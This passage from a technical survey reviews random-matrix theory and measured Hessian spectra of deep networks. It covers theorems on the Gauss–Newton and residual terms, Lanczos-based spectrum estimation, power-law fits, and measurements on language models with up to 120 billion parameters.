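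Training favours the aligned case. In a linear network that starts with W(k)W(k)ᵀ = W(k+1)ᵀW(k+1) for every pair of neighbouring layers, gradient descent with very small steps preserves this equality, which forces all layers to have the same nonzero singular values and matching directions. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto cite results that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, brings unequal layers closer to this balance. For balanced layers with singular values s1, s2, …, they derive one eigenvalue of H0 for each pair (i, j),

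(si^(2L) − sj^(2L))/(si² − sj²), or L·si^(2(L−1)) if si = sj,

again for uncorrelated inputs. Free multiplication of independent matrices has no part in this formula.

Alignment alone can produce separate groups of eigenvalues. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) considers balanced linear networks with uncorrelated inputs and a target matrix whose r nonzero singular values are all 1. By the formula above, after training, a pair of nonzero singular values gives an eigenvalue of L, and a pair with only one nonzero value gives an eigenvalue of 1. With L = 3, layers of 100 units and r = 10, there are 100 eigenvalues at 3, 1,800 at 1 and 28,100 at zero. In simulations for L = 2 to 7, the ratio between the two nonzero groups closely matched the predicted value of L. The data in this example have no preferred directions, so the result proves that depth and alignment can produce such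 groups without uneven data. It does not show that they usually do, since the weights must start with the same singular directions as the target. The ratio is also small in a network with few layers.

Pennington and Bahri assume independent inputs, but this assumption fails in deeper networks because the inputs of a later layer are the activations of the one before. Even when x has uncorrelated components of variance 1, the covariance of W1x is W1W1ᵀ, with eigenvalues from 0 to 4, and that of W2W1x has eigenvalues from 0 to 6.75. Nonlinear units can reduce these correlations, and activation functions with ζ = 0 remove their effect on the limiting spectrum, but ReLU and tanh are not among them. Correlations in the original data add to the problem. When Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto replaced decorrelated inputs with raw ones, their predictions for the largest eigenvalue failed immediately.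 The predictions still held with standard starting weights and changed only slightly with tanh units.

Training breaks the assumption that the errors are independent of H0, in shallow networks as well as deep ones. Even before training, the errors depend on the weights through ŷ, since e = ŷ − y. For squared loss and very wide networks, Jacot and colleagues showed that the error along each eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel decays as exp(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the training time in suitable units. With eigenvalues of 4 and 0.1, the first error is nearly gone at t = 5, while 61% of the second remains. The kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H0, so the remaining errors depend on H0.

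Assuming equal widths simplifies the calculation but hides zero eigenvalues that can appear when widths differ. Classifiers usually have far fewer outputs than hidden units. A linear network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has 89,400 weights. According to the rank formulas of Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, only 11,640 eigenvalues of its Hessian are nonzero if the inputs have full rank and the errors are not zero. H0 has rank at most 7,840 and H1 at most 3,900, so their ranges share only about 100 dimensions. With equal widths, H1 typically has full rank, so its range contains all of H0's. The equal-width network is therefore a poor guide to how the two matrices combine in a classifier, although a small overlap does not make them orthogonal, since their ranges can still lie at narrow angles.

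These formulas also work approximately for nonlinear networks, where most of the zero eigenvalues become tiny but nonzero. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, the number of eigenvectors predicted by the linear formula was enough to reproduce the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. The number of outputs, C, also affects the relative sizes of the Hessian's blocks. For random networks with one hidden layer, Dong and colleagues proved that as C grows, the blocks linking different hidden units' incoming weights shrink relative to the units' own blocks, in proportion to 1/√C.

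Squared loss is also a convenience, because the Hessian of any smooth loss divides into H0 and H1. Arjevani gives the general form, in which H0 has the loss's curvature with respect to the outputs between its two factors of first derivatives. For cross-entropy with two classes, this curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and the error has size 1 − p. The curvature and error are 0.25 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, and 0.0099 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Both parts of the Hessian therefore shrink as the fit improves, and H1 need not become small relative to H0 unless the errors cancel in the average. In Pennington and Bahri's model, lowering the energy shrinks only H1, so the model's threshold energy does not carry over to cross-entropy.

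| Assumption | Cause of failure | Part of the spectrum affected |
|---|---|---|
| H0 and H1 are freely independent | Depth: both contain the same weight matrices | Lower edge and index |
| H1 follows the formula for a single product | Depth: several overlapping blocks; smooth units add diagonal blocks | Negative eigenvalues; the mean as well for smooth units |
| H0 follows one Marchenko–Pastur law | Depth: each layer contributes products of different lengths | Both ends: more eigenvalues near zero, a longer upper tail |
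| Independent hidden features | Depth: each layer correlates the inputs of the next | Both ends of H0 |
| Independent weights | Training: successive layers align | Largest eigenvalues; separate groups of equal eigenvalues |
| Independent errors | Training: errors along large kernel eigenvalues disappear first | Size and shape of H1, and so the index |
| Equal widths and n outputs | Convenience: most classifiers have fewer outputs | Number of zero eigenvalues; overlap of H0 and H1 |
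| Squared loss | Convenience: cross-entropy also shrinks H0 as the fit improves | Scale of H0 and threshold energy |

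## Results proved for deep networks with random weights

Several theorems avoid the assumptions that fail in deep networks. They take the weights to be random and let some dimension of the problem go to infinity. Most describe H0 or the neural tangent kernel, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues up to scaling. The results depend heavily on whether the number of examples m stays fixed, grows with the width n, or grows with the number of parameters. L is again the number of weight matrices.

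### Fisher eigenvalues that grow with the width

In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) studied networks of any fixed depth with Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of outputs. They obtained the mean, second moment and maximum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues in the limit of large width, for any number of examples, but not the eigenvalue density.

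The largest eigenvalue follows from a simple property of the gradients. For a network with one output, let a be the squared length of the output's gradient on one example, and b the inner product of the gradients on two different examples. In a wide random network, a is nearly the same for every example and b for every pair. The kernel divided by m then has a/m on the diagonal and b/m everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are about

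(a + (m − 1)b)/m, which occurs once, and (a − b)/m, which occurs m − 1 times.

Both a and b grow in proportion to n. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, n inputs and weights of variance 2/n, the formulas of Karakida and colleagues give a = 2n and b = n/π. With n = m = 1,000, one eigenvalue is about 320 and the other 999 average 1.7. Gradient descent then needs a step size below 2/320, or about 0.006. A network with ten outputs has ten such large eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the same space as the average gradients of the ten outputs.

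In this example, b comes entirely from the positive average of the ReLU. Even unrelated inputs produce hidden activations with a common positive part, and b is n times the square of the average activation. Subtracting that average makes b zero to leading order, and the outlier disappears. Pennington and Worah's assumption of a zero average therefore excludes such outliers from their calculation. Biases can reintroduce them even for tanh, whose average is zero, because a unit's bias is the same for every example. Subtracting each output's mean over the dataset also removes them, and some forms of batch normalisation include this step.

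The outlier separates from the other eigenvalues as examples are added, not through width alone. With 10 examples instead of 1,000, the ReLU network has one eigenvalue of about 486 and nine of about 168, and all ten grow in proportion to the width n. When the number of examples m grows in proportion to n, Karakida and colleagues bound the largest eigenvalue after the outliers by a multiple of √n. This bound relies on the "gradient independence assumption", which treats the weights that carry gradients backwards as independent of the same weights in the forward pass.

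Many papers on the kernel write each weight as a standard normal parameter divided by √n. This scaling shrinks the squared gradients by a factor of order n. The kernel's largest eigenvalue is therefore the same outlier, rescaled so that it grows with the number of examples but no longer depends on the width.

With cross-entropy loss, there are still as many large eigenvalues as classes, but they differ in size instead of coinciding, and none is larger than its counterpart under squared loss. In simulations with two classes and a width of 2,000, the largest eigenvalue fell towards zero during training as the predicted probabilities approached the labels, while the largest eigenvalue under squared loss hardly changed.

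### The kernel when examples grow with the width

In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Fan and Wang (2020) derived the kernel's whole bulk spectrum for any fixed number of layers. In their limit, the width grows in proportion to the number of examples while the number of outputs stays fixed. They assume nearly perpendicular inputs and a smooth activation function with an average of zero and η = 1. The zero average again excludes outliers that grow with the problem size.

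The kernel has one term for each layer of weights. Apart from the last layer's, each term multiplies two m × m matrices entry by entry. One contains the inner products between examples of the layer's inputs, and the other the inner products of the gradients with respect to the layer's outputs. For two different examples, the second factor is close to a power of ζ. For an example paired with itself, it is close to the same power of η′. With h hidden layers, the kernel therefore has the same limiting spectrum as

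r·I + K(h) + ζK(h−1) + ζ²K(h−2) + … + ζʰK(0),

where K(k) contains the inner products of the activations in layer k, K(0) those of the inputs, and

r = (η′ − ζ) + (η′² − ζ²) + … + (η′ʰ − ζʰ).

None of the K matrices has negative eigenvalues, so the bulk begins at r or above. For the rescaled erf function, r is 0.31 with one hidden layer, or 14% of the mean eigenvalue, and 5.75 with five hidden layers, or 54% of the mean. In this limit, adding nonlinear layers therefore reduces the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues at the lower end, relative to the mean.

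The spectrum of each K(k) follows from that of K(k−1) in two steps. The first replaces every eigenvalue λ by 1 − ζ + ζλ, which moves it towards 1. The second spreads the eigenvalues out as finite sampling does for a covariance matrix, with m/n in place of φ. Together, the two steps change the variance of the eigenvalues from v to ζ²v + m/n. Fan and Wang simulated a network with 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 6,000 arctangent units, using 3,000 examples. By this formula, the variance rises from 3 at the input to about 4 at the last hidden layer.

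Each of the K matrices is a function of the one before, so they are not freely independent and their R-transforms do not add. Fan and Wang instead follow the inverse of the weighted sum from layer to layer, solving one equation per layer. Their program computes a density in a few seconds on a laptop.

The predictions closely matched simulated networks with Gaussian inputs. They also matched for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images after Fan and Wang removed the ten directions in which the images vary most. With those directions left in, the prediction still held for K(5) but not for the kernel. The theorem covers only random weights. When Fan and Wang trained a network with three hidden layers, the bulk stretched and large eigenvalues appeared separate from it.

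In this limit, unlike in Pennington and Bahri's, the capacity ratio φ tends to infinity, because the number of parameters grows like n² while the number of effective examples grows like n. Almost all eigenvalues of H0 are therefore zero.

In Benigni and Paquette's limit, described earlier, φ stays fixed, but the network has only one hidden layer and one output. The output weights contribute a matrix of relatively low rank (at most 100 with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10,000 examples), so it cannot change the bulk. But it can add outliers, whose number grows like √m. Benigni and Paquette leave this "mini-bulk" for later study.

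Benigni and Paquette's proof needs Gaussian first-layer weights but not Gaussian data. It uses the fact that, once the weights are fixed, the gradients on different examples are independent random vectors, which is true at any depth. A deep version would also need the spectrum for unlimited data, which they derive from the structure of a network with one hidden layer. Even with one hidden layer, that spectrum has a simple form only if the output weights all have the same size or the activation function's derivative is linear.

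### Many classes and the block structure

The theorem of Dong and colleagues mentioned earlier concerns the arrangement of the Hessian's entries, not the distribution of its eigenvalues. It applies to a network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of ReLU units, in the limit where the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion, and then the number of classes grows.

For squared loss, the block linking the incoming weights of two different hidden units has a typical size, relative to a single unit's own block, of

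√((1 + 4γ) / (4(1 + 2γ)C)),

where γ is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples and size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. For γ = 1, this is 0.20 with 10 classes and 0.02 with 1,000. The reason is that the block linking two units contains the inner product of their outgoing weight vectors. Two random vectors of C components become nearly perpendicular as C grows. For the output weights, the blocks linking different classes are exactly zero under squared loss, and under cross-entropy they shrink relative to the diagonal blocks in proportion to 1/C.

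A 2004 explanation attributed the near-block-diagonal pattern to cross-entropy. Dong and colleagues showed that the pattern also appears with squared loss when there are many classes, and is already present before training.

Even if each off-diagonal block is small, there can be so many of them that the matrix as a whole is not close to block-diagonal. With 4,096 hidden units, 1,000 classes and γ = 1, the formula implies that the sum of the squared entries outside the diagonal blocks is about 1.7 times the sum inside. The theorem avoids this problem by fixing the number of hidden units while C grows. It also omits the blocks that link the two layers. For ReLU units these are the blocks that contain H1, so the theorem describes only H0.

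### A single input and layers that preserve lengths

*The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry* (Hayase and Karakida, 2021) considers the Fisher matrix for a single input. The weight matrices are random rotations, up to a constant factor, and nearly all units have the same slope, so a small change in the input keeps almost the same length through every layer. The network has as many outputs as hidden units, and the width goes to infinity before the depth does.

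Apart from zeros and a constant factor, the eigenvalues are those of an n × n matrix F(L), which obeys

F(k+1) = q·I + W(k+1)·D(k)·F(k)·D(k)·W(k+1)ᵀ, starting from F(1) = q·I.

Here q is the mean squared activation, and D(k) again holds the slopes of the units in layer k. If all slopes are 1 and all weight matrices are rotations, each layer adds q to every eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues of F(L) all equal qL. The curvature grows with depth even though the signals do not, because each added layer has weights that also affect the output.

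The slopes of a nonlinear network cannot all be equal. Suppose a share s of the units in each layer is saturated, with slope zero, and the rest have a common slope. Hayase and Karakida showed that for large L a fraction 1 − (L − 1)s of the eigenvalues of F(L) equals the largest eigenvalue, which still grows in proportion to L. Their training experiments used a piecewise linear version of tanh that saturates at about 2.8 standard deviations, so s is about 0.5%. The formula then gives a fraction of 96% for L = 10 and 53% for L = 100. The theorem requires s to shrink like 1/L, so it applies to networks that are close to linear at the start of training.

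For L = 3, they found the exact spectrum without this restriction. If q = 1 and each layer has half of its slopes equal to 0 and half equal to 1, then half of the eigenvalues equal 1. The rest lie between 2 and 3, with density 1/(2π√((x − 2)(3 − x))). This has the same shape as the eigenvalue density of the sum of two freely independent matrices with eigenvalues ±1.

A largest eigenvalue of about L (for q = 1) implies that the step size must stay below 2/L when training on one example at a time. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on CIFAR-10, training accuracy collapsed at step sizes close to 2/L over a wide range of depths. The theorem does not extend to the Fisher matrix of a whole dataset, which also depends on the inner products between the gradients of different examples. In simulations, the largest eigenvalue of that matrix departed from the single-input pattern as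 the number of inputs grew.

### Freeness of weights and slopes

Hayase and Karakida multiplied the S-transforms of F(k) and D(k)² to find the spectrum of F(k+1). They assumed that the two matrices are freely independent, which is not obvious because the slopes in D(k) depend on the weights.

*Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (Collins and Hayase, 2021) proves asymptotic freeness when the weight matrices are random rotations. Let x be the activations entering a layer with weight matrix W, and let U be a random rotation that leaves x in place. Replacing W by WU changes nothing the network computes for this input, because WUx = Wx. WU also has the same distribution as W. The activation function's slopes therefore depend on W only through its action on x. In the other n − 1 directions, W can be replaced by a fresh rotation independent of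 the slopes, and the one remaining direction has no effect in the limit of large n.

For Gaussian weights, Yang (2020) proved a more general result in *Tensor Programs III*. It covers any architecture that combines matrix multiplications with functions applied to each coordinate, including networks that reuse a matrix. In the limit of infinite width, every weight matrix is freely independent of the others and of all diagonal matrices formed by bounded functions of the network's activations. The slopes of ReLU and tanh units are such functions. Collins and Hayase also list a 2020 paper by Leonid Pastur among the works on freeness with Gaussian weights.

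These theorems justify the earlier calculations of how a change in the input spreads through a random network. Yang makes no claim about trained weights. H0 is formed from the matrix of derivatives with respect to the parameters, which Yang treats as a related but distinct case.

### The Hessian of very wide networks during training

Of these theorems, only the one in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* covers both H1 and training. Jacot and colleagues fix the number of examples and outputs, use the kernel scaling described above, and let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. The activation function must have four bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. They show that over any fixed length of training time

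Tr(Hᵏ) ≈ Tr(H0ᵏ) + Tr(H1ᵏ) for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where Tr is the sum of the eigenvalues, not their average. Under squared loss, the terms for H0 stay constant during training. For H1, the sums of third and higher powers vanish from the start. Jacot and colleagues list as a result that Tr(H1²) stays constant, but their theorem makes it a quadratic function of the errors, so it falls to zero as the network fits its data.

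A linear network with one input x = 1 and one hidden layer illustrates the scaling. Its output is ŷ = (1/√n) Σ vᵢuᵢ, with standard normal weights uᵢ and vᵢ. With n = 10,000 and an error of 1, H0 has a single nonzero eigenvalue of about 2, while H1 has 10,000 eigenvalues at +0.01 and 10,000 at −0.01. The squares of H1's eigenvalues sum to 2, but their fourth powers sum to only 0.0002.

The additive formula depends on the earlier claim that H0 and H1 become orthogonal. The claim is correct in this limit, but it doesn't imply that the eigenvectors of H0 are orthogonal to those of H1. For any two symmetric matrices, the size of H0H1 is at most the size of H0 times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H1. With a fixed number of examples, the size of H0 stays bounded while the largest absolute eigenvalue of H1 tends to zero, so the product vanishes however the eigenvectors are aligned. In the linear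 example, the product reaches its bound of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the two matrices overlap as much as their eigenvalues allow.

Applying a random rotation to H1 would leave this bound unchanged, so two freely independent matrices with the same eigenvalues would also become orthogonal. The theorem therefore does not contradict Pennington and Bahri's assumption, although Jacot and colleagues contrast the two. Free independence even holds trivially here, because H0 has bounded eigenvalues and the share of them that is nonzero vanishes. Any such matrix is freely independent of any other matrix with bounded eigenvalues.

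Negative curvature survives because H0 has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are effective examples, so adding it to H1 can remove at most that many negative eigenvalues. In the linear example, at least 9,999 of the 10,000 remain. With two or more hidden layers, the number of negative eigenvalues grows with the width, but the number of parameters grows faster. The index α therefore tends to zero at any energy, so a threshold like ε_c has no meaning in the infinite-width limit.

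Orthogonality also depends on the scaling. Dividing the output by a further √n and multiplying the step size by n makes H1 larger by a factor of √n relative to H0, and the kernel then changes during training. In the linear example, the eigenvalues of H1 become ±1 and the size of H0H1 becomes 2, so the matrices are no longer orthogonal. Under this scaling, Jacot and colleagues give only the first two moments at the start of training, and these depend on the conjecture that their theorem also holds when all layers widen together.

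In the limiting regime it assumes, the theorem is accurate at realistic widths. For networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units each, trained on 256 images of digits, the first four moments closely matched the predictions during training.

### What remains unproved for H0 and H1

The proofs of freeness concern the weights and slopes from which H0 and H1 are built. They do not imply that H0 and H1 are freely independent of each other, because H0 and H1 share their weight matrices and slopes. For example, if A and B are freely independent, A and A + B are not, unless A is a multiple of the identity. For linear networks with L = 3, the average τ(H0·H1²) calculated earlier rules out free independence when the errors are independent noise.

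The theorems also use different limits, so they cannot simply be combined:

| Theorem | What grows | What stays fixed | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karakida and colleagues | Width, with any number of examples | Outputs, depth | Mean, second moment and largest eigenvalues of H0 |
| Fan and Wang | Width and examples in proportion | Outputs, depth | Bulk of the kernel |
| Benigni and Paquette | Inputs and width; examples in proportion to parameters | One output, one hidden layer | Bulk of the kernel |
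| Dong and colleagues | Inputs and examples in proportion, then classes | Hidden units, one hidden layer | Sizes of blocks within each layer |
| Hayase and Karakida | Width and outputs together, then depth | One example | Spectrum of H0 for that example |
| Jacot and colleagues | Width of each layer in turn | Examples, outputs, depth | Moments of H0, H1 and their sum during training |

Answering Pennington and Bahri's question about the index requires a limit in which the number of effective examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters and H1 does not become negligible. Benigni and Paquette's limit meets the condition on examples, but their theorem covers only the kernel of a network with one hidden layer. A theorem on the index would also have to account for how the errors depend on the weights. Jacot and colleagues could track this dependence through training only because their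 kernel stays constant.

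## Spectra measured in trained deep networks

No theorem describes the whole Hessian of a deep network that has learned from real data, so researchers have measured its spectrum. They estimate it from products of the Hessian with a small number of vectors. These estimates locate outliers well but do not resolve most of the bulk.

### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

For very large models, the second differentiation pass needed for a Hessian–vector product Hv is often impractical, and a difference of two gradients can replace it:

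Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + tv) − ∇L(θ − tv)) / 2t,

where t is a small step. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, split the error of this formula into two parts. One comes from changes in curvature along the step and grows like t². The other comes from rounding errors in the gradients and grows like 1/t. In 32-bit arithmetic, they put the best step between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The formula also averages the curvature between the two points, so in a ReLU network it picks up the jumps at the kinks that automatic differentiation omits.

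The Lanczos algorithm turns such products into approximate eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector q1 of length 1, the probe. Each step multiplies the latest vector by H, removes the parts that lie along the two latest vectors, and rescales the rest to length 1:

β(k+1)·q(k+1) = Hq(k) − α(k)·q(k) − β(k)·q(k−1), with α(k) = q(k)ᵀHq(k).

After m steps, the α's fill the diagonal of an m × m matrix and the β's fill the positions directly above and below it. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called Ritz values, estimate eigenvalues of the Hessian. Each Ritz value has a weight, the square of the first entry of its unit eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1. The m Ritz values and their weights approximate the histogram of all P eigenvalues.

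The method works because the probe v is random. If its entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the average of vᵀHᵏv is the trace of Hᵏ. One probe therefore gives an estimate of every moment of the spectrum, and the Ritz values reproduce the first 2m − 1 of these estimates.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relative error of a one-probe trace estimate falls like 1/√P, where P is the number of parameters, if the spectrum's moments do not depend on P. But if ten equal outliers made up nearly the whole trace, one Gaussian probe would have a typical error of 45%, however many parameters the network had. For a related quantity, the trace of the Hessian's square root, the paper's worst-case guarantee requires almost 8,900 probes for 10% accuracy with 95% confidence. Finzi and colleagues consider this bound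 far too cautious, and many published spectra use a single probe.

Lanczos finds isolated extreme eigenvalues quickly, but it replaces the bulk with a few spikes and cannot distinguish zero eigenvalues from very small ones. For example, if the spectrum follows the semicircle law from −2 to 2, ten steps give ten Ritz values between −1.92 and 1.92. A matrix with only those ten distinct eigenvalues, in the right proportions, would give exactly the same result.

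In exact arithmetic all the vectors q(k) are perpendicular, but rounding errors gradually spoil this, and the algorithm then finds some eigenvalues more than once. The false copies are called ghosts. Preventing them requires storing every earlier vector and making each new one perpendicular to all of them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each vector takes 280 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic.

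### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

In early measurements published in 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues found that most eigenvalues of the Hessian were close to zero and a few were much larger. There were roughly as many large eigenvalues as classes that the network had to distinguish. Between 2018 and 2020, Vardan Papyan found that the outliers in larger image classifiers come from the Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues followed the spectrum through training in 2019. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) summarises their work as showing that isolated large eigenvalues appeared quickly and that the gradient became concentrated in the directions of their eigenvectors.

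Pennington and Bahri's model has no outliers, but the outliers in measured spectra do not by themselves refute it. A limiting density does not depend on any fixed number of eigenvalues, and Karakida and colleagues had derived one large eigenvalue per output even for random networks. Later theories explain the outliers by the structure of the data. Comparing the classical laws with the bulk of the spectrum tests them more directly.

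### The classical laws against trained image classifiers

In *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, Granziol (2020) measured the Hessian spectra of two image classifiers, VGG-16 (about 15.3 million parameters) and PreResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Neither spectrum had a semicircular bulk. Both had a tall peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk, and outliers, some of them negative.

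The separate parts of VGG-16's Hessian did not match random matrix predictions either. CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images give 5 million effective examples and a capacity ratio φ of about 3. At that ratio, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that two thirds of the Gauss–Newton term's eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between about 0.56 and 7.6 times the mean, with a gap between the two groups. The measured spectrum had no gap, and most of its nonzero eigenvalues were close to zero, with the density falling rapidly farther out.

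The spectrum of the residual term had a sharp peak at zero and decaying tails instead of a semicircle. It also had outliers, smaller than those of the Gauss–Newton term, whereas Papyan had found that the residual term contributed none. The term did not vanish when the network classified every training image correctly, because a correctly classified image can still have a positive cross-entropy loss.

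Finite size cannot explain these differences. Granziol cites convergence rates of order P^(−1/4), which is about 0.016 for VGG-16. The comparison shows that the Wishart and Wigner laws fail as general descriptions of trained classifiers, but it does not test Pennington and Bahri's model in the setting they chose, because the networks differ from theirs in depth and loss function.

The same paper also criticises the spin-glass theory on mathematical grounds. The proof that critical points are arranged in layers relies on a Gaussian Wigner matrix being extremely unlikely to have an unusual spectrum. Matrices with non-Gaussian entries can have the same semicircular spectrum without deviations from it being as unlikely, and outliers invalidate the proof. Even a perfect semicircle in a real network would therefore not have established the layers.

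Two alternatives fitted better. The first, a product of several independent Gaussian matrices, produces a peak at zero and long tails. For the Gauss–Newton term, Granziol multiplied a product of five such matrices by its transpose and obtained spectra similar in shape to the measured ones. This is consistent with the algebra of deep networks, where such products appear naturally.

The fit to the residual term is harder to interpret. Granziol used the density

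ρ(λ) ∝ |λ|^(−2 + 2/l)

for a product of l matrices. This formula describes eigenvalues spread over the complex plane, because a product of independent matrices is generally not symmetric. A Hessian is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues. As a density on the real line, the formula would have infinite area near zero for any l of 2 or more. Its good fit away from zero is a useful description of the tails, but it does not identify a random matrix that could replace the Wigner matrix in Pennington and Bahri's calculation.

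The second alternative is a sparse random matrix, in which each row has only a small, fixed number of nonzero entries. Its spectrum also has a peak at zero and tails beyond the semicircle's edges. But the sampled rows of VGG-16's Hessian were not sparse in this sense, since only about 8% of their entries were below 10⁻⁸ in size, although 84% were below 10⁻⁶. Granziol concluded that sparsity matters but does not fully explain the spectrum. Both comparisons were by eye, and neither alternative predicts an index.

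### Power laws

Xie and colleagues described the large eigenvalues by a simple rule. If λ(k) is the k-th largest eigenvalue, then

λ(k) ≈ λ(1)·k^(−s), with s close to 1.

If the kth largest eigenvalue scales as k^(−s) with s near 1, the tenth eigenvalue is about a tenth of the largest, and the thousandth about a thousandth. The corresponding density falls as λ^(−β), with β = 1 + 1/s, or about 2. The Marchenko–Pastur and semicircle laws, by contrast, end at sharp edges.

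They tested the rule mainly on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on four image datasets. For roughly the 1,000 largest eigenvalues, they measured the largest vertical distance between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. They would reject the power law at the 5% level if this distance exceeded 0.043.

| Dataset | Distance before training | Distance after training | Fitted β |
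|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.097 | 0.013 | 1.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.028 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.094 | 0.032 | 1.91 |

The test rejected the power law for every untrained network but for none of the trained ones. The power law also held across many training methods, but it failed for a single-layer network with too few parameters. The fit covers only the top eigenvalues, and about ten outliers deviate from it, so the power law describes only an intermediate range of the spectrum.

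Xie and colleagues derive the form of the law by maximising an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, together with a term for the volume of a minimum. The exponent is a free constant in this derivation, so it does not explain why β is close to 2. They exclude untrained networks, which they consider far from equilibrium.

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to language models. It reports that the power-law spectrum can predict, during training, how well a model performs on new data, while the usual measures based on sharpness (the size of the curvature) become nearly useless. Another version of the abstract limits the prediction to "some occasions". According to Granziol and Juarev, the models in Tang and colleagues' study all had fewer than a billion parameters.

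### Language models with up to 120 billion parameters

*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) introduced software that spreads Hessian–vector products over several processors, and applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model that DeepSeek had trained further. Ten Lanczos steps on a quarter of the text in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave the following Ritz values. A single eigenvalue has an average weight of 1/P, so multiplying a Ritz value's weight by P gives roughly the number of eigenvalues it represents.

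| Ritz value | Weight | Approximate number of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| −82,222 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 |
| −81,375 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 |
| −22,339 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 |
| 0.0145 | 1.0000 | nearly all 70 billion |
| 4,249 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 |
| 11,932 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.6 |

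All but about 50 of the eigenvalues are in a single spike near zero. Errors in 32-bit arithmetic are around 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue, or about 0.01 here, so the spike's measured position of 0.0145 is hardly distinguishable from zero. The measurement cannot give the index because it shows roughly 22 large negative eigenvalues, but not how many of the billions near zero are negative.

Some of the values may also be artefacts. The two most negative ones differ by only 1%, and Granziol did not reorthogonalise the vectors after each step, so one could be a ghost, a false copy of the other. In a second run, on news text, a Ritz value near −29,400 had a weight of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, equivalent to about two ten-millionths of one eigenvalue, so it is almost certainly an artefact. Granziol advises taking fewer than 20 steps without reorthogonalisation because ghosts had appeared by step 25 in a smaller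 model. Granziol mentions hundreds of leading eigenvalues in the introduction, but ten steps yield at most ten values.

Granziol found the large negative eigenvalues strange, because a trained model should not have directions in which the loss can fall so steeply. But training had not brought this model to a critical point of its loss on these articles. Away from a critical point, negative curvature does not indicate a saddle, and Pennington and Bahri's relation between index and energy does not apply.

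The measured spectrum also depends on the text used. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used more of the Pile, its training data. They remained on Wikipedia text, which Granziol treats as unfamiliar to the model, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) gave a compact spectrum without outliers, while news text gave a long tail and more outliers as the sample grew.

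Small samples also exaggerate the extremes of the spectrum. When Finzi and colleagues reduced the sample for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model from 1% of the Pile to 0.01%, the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative eigenvalues both rose. Granziol and Juarev increased the sample for a 160-million-parameter model from 1% to 30% and found little change.

Granziol and Juarev then estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, which they believe is the first such estimate at this scale. The spectrum also had very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev suggest that the model had not memorised the text, but call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. The estimate has limits similar to those of the earlier study. It used ten Lanczos steps, did not correct for ghosts, and used sequences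 of only 64 tokens, far shorter than the texts such models normally process.

The step t in the gradient difference is another source of uncertainty. With the 160-million-parameter model, clear outliers appeared for t between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² they vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A badly chosen step can create false evidence for random matrix theory. For the largest model, Granziol and Juarev used 10⁻⁴, which worked for the small one but is below their theoretical estimate of the best step.

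### Testing the block-diagonal approximation

Many practical methods treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, with one block for each layer and no curvature linking different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption with a random vector v. For each layer, they computed the layer's part of Hv twice, once with the full v and once with v set to zero in all other layers. The two results would be equal if the Hessian were block-diagonal.

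For Qwen, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the average relative error was 0.94 and the average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.31. Predicting zero for every entry would give an error of 1, so the approximation was barely better.

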